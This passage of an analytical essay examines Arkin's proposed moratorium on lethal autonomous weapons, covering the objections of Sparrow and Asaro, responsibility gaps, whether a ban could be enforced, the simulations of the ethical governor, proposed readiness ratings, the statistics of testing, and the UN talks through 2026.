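Sparrow argues that even a machine that passed Arkin's test might not be good enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot be excused on the grounds that other soldiers usually kill three. Armies can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the law perfectly, even though they seldom do. A commander who sends out a machine that will predictably break the law sometimes must believe that only the final number of dead civilians matters. Sparrow calls this reasoning consequentialist, meaning that it judges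 actions by their results, and considers it controversial in the ethics of war.

One reply is that civilians would choose the safer weapon. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between robots and badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds are choosing under threat, so they have not really consented. He is right about consent, but their preference is still good evidence of what would be better for them, and a government would need a strong reason to ignore it.

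Asaro separates the question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well from whether it should make them at all. In his view, a killing in war is legitimate only if a person has considered the particular case and judged it justified. He thinks commanders can delegate their authority to subordinates, because subordinates are also responsible people, but not to a machine. He argues that a defendant in court similarly has a right to have human beings consider the case, and that a computer with a lower error rate would not satisfy that right.

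Sparrow's own objection concerns respect. He adopts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that soldiers must treat even the people they kill as persons. An attacker who spares noncombatants does this by recognising that they may have a right not to be attacked. If a robot chooses the victim, it may seem that nobody has decided whether that person should die.

Sparrow then finds a weakness in this argument, which works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, much like an officer who fires a cruise missile at people he cannot identify. Sparrow therefore relies instead on what using a robot to kill expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person. In the same way, he argues, sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He admits that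 this argument depends partly on social convention, and that relying on it makes the case against LAWS much weaker than critics might like.

Asaro and Sparrow object to a machine making the decision to kill, so no test of a weapon's performance could answer them. Their objection would apply even if the error rate fell to zero. Evidence about public attitudes might change Sparrow's mind, though. He relies on a survey that found strong hostility to robots with a licence to kill, and Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban. If people came to regard LAWS as they now regard cruise missiles, Sparrow's argument from convention would be much weaker.

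Research could still show how many lives would be lost by upholding the principle. If LAWS halved civilian deaths, a government that refused to use them for reasons of respect would have to justify that to the families of those who died. Sparrow's argument mainly concerns respect for enemy soldiers, but civilians would suffer much of the harm from forgoing the weapons. Arkin's complaint that a ban ignores these civilians is strongest in this case. If the reduction in deaths were small or uncertain, putting the principle first would be much easier to justify.

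Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that LAWS are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly. On that view, fewer deaths overall would not be enough if an army protected its own soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers built it to learn, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander did not order the attack, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow argued that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody is responsible. Goose also thought it could be difficult to hold an operator, officer, programmer or manufacturer to account.

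Arkin answers that a human always remains responsible, because a commander gives the robot its mission. Simpson and Müller support him by comparing the robot to a child soldier. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are responsible for it. Simpson and Müller argue that those who send out a machine that may kill unlawfully are likewise responsible for what it does.

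This is a good answer to the moral question, but a criminal conviction requires more. In the UNODA collection, Davison explained that programmers and commanders may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires, because they did not know where or when the machine would attack. A court could still convict a commander who recklessly used a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour. The state would also be responsible under international law, and a manufacturer might be liable for a defect. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than Sparrow's example suggests, and concerns a careful commander whose well-tested weapon does something unlawful that nobody foresaw.

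Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case. They compare it to a sound bridge that collapses in a flood so rare that engineers could reasonably decide not to build for it. They conclude that governments have a duty to set and enforce the standard of reliability, which supports Arkin's call for regulation. By 2016 Sparrow himself called his argument about responsibility controversial and thought it probably depended on a stricter idea of autonomy than many planned weapons would meet.

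### Would a ban hold?

Goose argued that regulation would fail in wartime. An army allowed to use LAWS in one place will be tempted to use them elsewhere when it is losing, and once the weapons are legitimate, factories will mass-produce them. He thought a ban would stigmatise them so strongly that even countries outside the treaty would hesitate to use them. His model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the United States at first opposed. Governments came to see that their forces would be safer if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did.

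He wanted the ban to cover only work on technology that has no use except in LAWS or that its developers explicitly intend for them, not AI research in general. Work on software that helps soldiers recognise civilians could therefore continue, but Arkin's own work on restraining armed robots might well be banned. Arkin is right that such a treaty would cut short some relevant research, though less than he suggests.

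Arkin cites the twelfth-century ban on the crossbow as evidence that nobody could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre agrees that the crossbow ban failed, but he also lists successful bans, including those on biological weapons and on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. The crossbow example alone therefore does not show that bans generally fail.

Scharre found that states hold back from using a weapon mainly because they fear retaliation. The major powers of the Second World War all had chemical weapons but did not use them against one another, while Japan used them against China, which had none. He also found that bans last longer when the weapon is horrible but not very useful, when few countries can make it, and when states can see that others are complying.

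LAWS do badly on most of these conditions. They could act quickly and fight without radio links, so they are worth much more to an army than blinding lasers were. Many countries could build them. A permitted weapon and a prohibited one might also differ only in their software, which an outsider cannot see.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach favours a ban but acknowledges these obstacles in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, also in Communications of the ACM. A lethal robot may differ from a non-lethal one by a few lines of code, which the owner could add after an inspection. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, so it is hard to say exactly what a treaty would prohibit. Wallach expects more violations than there have been of the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

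One supporter of a ban thinks it would be worth having even if some states broke it. Iraq and Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, but other states did not adopt the weapons in response, and the ban gave governments a clear basis for condemning the offenders. This is a good reply to Arkin, whose argument works only if a ban would be useless, not just imperfect.

Wallach proposes a principle that machines must not make life-and-death decisions, with some exceptions. Missile defences would be exempt from the start, and technical advances might justify other exemptions later. Anyone who wanted an exemption would have to show that people could control the weapon and answer for its use. Arkin's 2020 position is similar, since he would also suspend the use of these weapons in war until someone had made the case for them. But he would end the suspension for weapons that passed his test, while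 Wallach would keep prohibition as the permanent rule.

Russell discusses a partial ban that would set a minimum size and explosive payload for LAWS. This would be easier to verify than a full ban because inspectors can weigh a drone even if they cannot read its software. It would rule out swarms of tiny drones but leave autonomous tanks and submarines legal. The model is the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell considers this better than nothing, but he dislikes it because governments would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

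### Would a moratorium be easier to enforce?

A moratorium would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban, because inspectors would have to look for the same hidden software. A state that expected the moratorium to end soon would have less reason to cheat, but that advantage would shrink if the moratorium lasted for decades.

Scharre notes that many early treaties banned the use of a weapon but let states develop and stockpile it, and that these bans often collapsed during war. Arkin's moratorium would have the same weakness because it would suspend only deployment. Governments could keep tested prototypes ready and put them into service in a crisis. Restraint can survive such stockpiles when both sides fear retaliation, as it did with chemical weapons in the Second World War, but it did not protect countries that had no way to retaliate.

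Governments could also evade the moratorium by exploiting the condition for ending it. A government could announce that its weapon had passed the test, and others would struggle to disprove this without seeing the weapon's software and data. Under a permanent ban, that claim would be no defence. Arkin also argued in 2015 against stigmatising the weapons, although stigma is one of the few penalties that do not depend on inspections. A ban would be no harder to enforce than a moratorium, so Arkin cannot prefer a moratorium on those grounds, though he can prefer it because it leaves more room for research.

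## Whether the moratorium's condition can be met

Arkin would end the moratorium once someone shows that machines spare civilians better than soldiers do. He used a US Army grant to build software to restrain an armed robot, and in 2025 he proposed a way to measure how well a weapon follows legal and ethical rules. But neither the tests of the software nor the proposal compares a weapon with soldiers.

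### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin's prototype is called the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running at a safe speed. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the design. The governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, so it can only block shots that the software has proposed.

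Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), described how it reaches a decision. The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, somebody has accepted responsibility and there is a military need. It then makes four checks:

1. **Identification.** The robot must be certain enough of what the target is. If it is not, it holds fire and can move to get a better view.
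2. **Prohibitions.** Engineers write the bans in IHL and in the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) as logical statements. If the attack would break even one of them, the governor blocks it.
3. **Obligation.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. It is not enough that the law permits it.
4. **Collateral damage.** The governor searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

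The design favours restraint because the governor blocks an attack if any check fails. It then reports the reason to the human commander. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it also signals friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

Arkin and his students ran the governor in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft on a hunter-killer mission finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The aircraft's ordinary control software always proposes to fire on an identified enemy, but here the governor blocks the attack and informs the commander. One of the governor's rules forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, and the simulation counts the cemetery as one.

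In a harder scenario, from Arkin's 2009 book, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

These runs show that software can apply a legal rule correctly when it has the right facts, but not that a robot could obtain those facts. In both scenarios the aircraft has identified the enemy before the governor begins, and in the funeral scenario the system also treats the cemetery as a protected place. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming accurate identification, which was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", so the tests did not measure distinction.

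The funeral scenario also shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of rules. The rule that saved the mourners protects landmarks, so it would not have stopped an attack on the same people burying a comrade in an open field.

The 2012 paper also put numbers on the "guilt" mechanism that Sharkey and Suchman compared to a thermostat. After an attack the robot compares the damage with what it had predicted. In one simulated mission an unmanned rotorcraft drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian harm, but kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Its guilt rises by

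0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The robot loses its most destructive weapons first as guilt accumulates, and at 100 it is no longer allowed to fire. Inside the brackets, the two deaths add only 2 points. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for civilian deaths and building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. The multiplier of 0.75 depends on the mission's importance. A more important mission could have a lower multiplier, so the same deaths would count for less.

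Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, so the total can't be used to judge a real weapon. The formula is structured mostly to penalise excessive harm, whereas Arkin's 2020 condition for ending the moratorium counts all noncombatant casualties.

Arkin (2009) stated in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, that the project had met all its goals. Those goals were to survey opinion about lethal robots and to build an ethical code into a robot's controller. They did not include comparing robots with soldiers.

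In 2017 Arkin estimated that the use of ethical machines in battle was a decade or two away, which means some time between 2027 and 2037. Machine vision has improved greatly since he built the governor, so his assumption about identification is more plausible than it was in 2012. But a system that recognises trucks and hospitals well in good images may still fail in smoke, or against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and only tests under those conditions can show whether it does.

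### A rating for autonomous weapons

Arkin returned to the question of proof in August 2025 with *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which proposes a rating for how ready a weapon is to act legally and ethically on a particular mission. His co-authors are Alan Wagner of Penn State University and Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

Testers cannot directly check the claim that the weapon acts ethically, so they divide it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, and divide those again until they reach claims they can check by observation. The paper calls the resulting branching diagram an ethics knowledge graph. The observations at the bottom concern what the weapon sensed, how it interpreted its surroundings and how it decided whether to attack.

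They then choose a mission, such as the attack on the convoy near the hospital, and use software to generate many variations of it. Before simulating any of them, they score the mission's ethical difficulty and the weapon's ethical capability, judging the capability from the weapon's design and testing records. During the simulations, they score the weapon's "ethical activity", meaning what it does in each variation.

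Together, these scores produce an Autonomy Readiness Level. For the principle of responsibility, a 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers are percentage improvements on that minimum. Testers can add letters for conduct that goes beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian casualties as far as possible or a B for fighting more honourably.

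The paper is a proposal. It contains no ratings of actual weapons and no simulation results, and it labels its sample graph "under development".

Even a high rating would not meet Arkin's condition for ending the moratorium, because it compares the weapon with the legal minimum rather than with the record of human soldiers. If soldiers usually do much better than the minimum, a weapon could score well above 1 and still perform worse than they do. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement on legal compliance would measure. The optional A is closer to what Arkin has asked for since 2013, but it describes an effort to spare civilians, which may fail.

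The method could still become a fair test if testers also put soldiers and the operators of remotely controlled weapons through the same simulated missions and scored them in the same way. If these people had sensors as good as those of the autonomous weapons, the test would also supply the comparison that Arkin's case lacks.

Scoring the difficulty of missions would make such a comparison fairer. Armed forces would probably give robots the simplest missions first, such as guarding an empty border strip, and leave house searches to soldiers. The robots would then have a better record even if they had worse judgement. In April 2026 the same four researchers, with Wagner as lead author, presented *Quantifying Ethical Difficulty* at a conference on practical and professional ethics in St. Louis, according to Arkin's vita. The paper's subtitle describes a framework for benchmarking the decisions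 of LAWS.

DARPA funded the 2025 paper, and Arkin and colleagues say its purpose comes from DARPA's programme on Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult future missions will be and how ready autonomous systems are to carry them out. In the paper, "military operational values" include the commander's intent as well as IHL and ethics, so a benchmark could credit a weapon for completing its mission as well as for sparing civilians. These goals will sometimes conflict, and a single rating could hide which one took priority.

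The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* links ASIMOV to the belief, which it disputes, that AI will protect civilians by making fewer mistakes than people. The programme does not depend on that belief, since a good benchmark could also show that a weapon performs worse than soldiers. But outsiders have reason to be wary of the programme's results, because the buyer of the weapons pays for the benchmark and a manufacturer's employees help design it.

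The 2025 paper mentions neither a moratorium nor a ban. It says autonomous weapons will "become commonplace" and presents the ratings as a way for military testers, commanders and operators to deploy these weapons with justified confidence. This is equally consistent with Arkin still supporting a moratorium, since one with a performance condition needs a way to measure performance, and with his having given up on it. A short technical paper is unlikely to show a change in his policy views, and his 2020 article remains the clearest statement of them.

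In 2020, Arkin left open who would decide that a weapon had passed. The paper suggests that the armed forces that wanted to use the weapon would rate it themselves. That may be enough for a national rule, but not for an international moratorium among rivals.

### How much testing would be enough?

A calculation shows how much evidence a claim of safety needs. If a weapon's true rate of unlawful attacks is *p*, its chance of completing *n* representative trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers who see no unlawful attacks in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an unlawful attack, or about 4,700 trials in total if there is one.

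A simulator can easily run that many trials, but making them representative is hard. Three thousand small variations on one convoy attack mostly test the weapon against one problem, and reveal little about how it would treat a family fleeing in a pickup truck. Once enemies learn what the weapon looks for, they will also change their behaviour, for example by moving in civilian vehicles. And if engineers change the recognition software, they can't assume the earlier trial results still apply.

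Testers would also have to know how often soldiers make unlawful attacks under the same conditions. The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq did not count errors per attack.

Investigators could collect evidence during a moratorium by running the software alongside weapons that people control. The software would receive the same sensor data and record whether it would have fired, but it would have no connection to the trigger. This would test it in real battle conditions, and investigators could later compare its choices with those of the soldiers. The method would work less well where nobody can establish afterwards who the dead were, and it could not show what would have happened if the software had fired when the soldiers did not.

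Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models that advise military commanders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested such models in simulated conflicts and found differences large enough for the choice of model to affect the level of legal and moral risk. Those models support human decisions, so the results do not show how an autonomous weapon would perform. They do suggest that each product should be tested separately, because a good result for one system is weak evidence about another.

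People also disagree about whether matching or beating soldiers is a high enough standard. In the opinion survey that Arkin completed for the Army in 2007, 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. People with military experience and policymakers were more likely than roboticists or the general public to want the same standards for both. The participants were mostly young, educated men who were comfortable with technology, so the percentage does not measure world opinion. Still, most of them wanted more from robots than Arkin's test would require, even though the group generally had a positive attitude to robots.

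Even a reliable error rate would leave out how often armies used the weapon. In another invented example, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill one civilian in 2% of them, for a total of 20 deaths. Robots do so in only 1% of attacks, but because they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the army uses them for 3,000 attacks. They kill 30 civilians despite having half the soldiers' error rate.

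Whether total casualties would rise depends on what the extra attacks replace. If the robots replaced artillery fire on a town, the total might fall even though the army used them more often. If they attacked targets the army would otherwise have left alone, the total would rise. Arkin's 2020 test does not specify whether it counts casualties per attack or over the whole war. Tests before deployment can measure only casualties per attack. His limits on missions would help contain the total over the war, and a cap on the number of weapons would help more.

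### Deployment without a moratorium

No international moratorium is in force, and armed forces have not waited for proof. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, according to activists, armies in a few conflict zones have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not widely. The war in Ukraine has strengthened the military case for such weapons, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

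This use could in principle help to answer Arkin's question, but only if armies record every attack, investigate who died and let outsiders examine the records. A government at war has strong reasons to keep such information secret.

The United States permits LAWS under a Pentagon directive revised in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the revision, has said the war in Ukraine was part of the reason for it, according to the debate newsletter *Part I — The Policy Debate*. Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of LAWS through 2029, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year. Like the 2012 version, the directive relies on human judgement, testing and review. It does not make approval depend on how the weapons compare with soldiers.

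In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. The group feared that with less time the operator would approve attacks without evaluating them. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is very little time to judge proportionality.

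The same group also wanted Congress to require AI systems to pass certification before the military buys them. Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, likewise made certification one of four principles for using LAWS, along with authority, restriction and accountability. Arkin's test would fit naturally into certification if its designers added a comparison with human performance.

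Governments at the UN have moved slowly towards regulation. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, as its chair told delegates in a United Nations transcript. The parties to the CCW then held a review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

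If all 98 belonged to the convention, they made up well over half of its 128 parties, but a majority cannot decide anything there. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported. It left the experts to recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", though António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding deal that year. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

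Governments are discussing regulation without having suspended deployment, and armed forces may still deploy any LAWS they judge lawful. Arkin's 2017 estimate implied that ethical robots would reach the battlefield in 2027 at the earliest, a year before the experts' new deadline of 2028.
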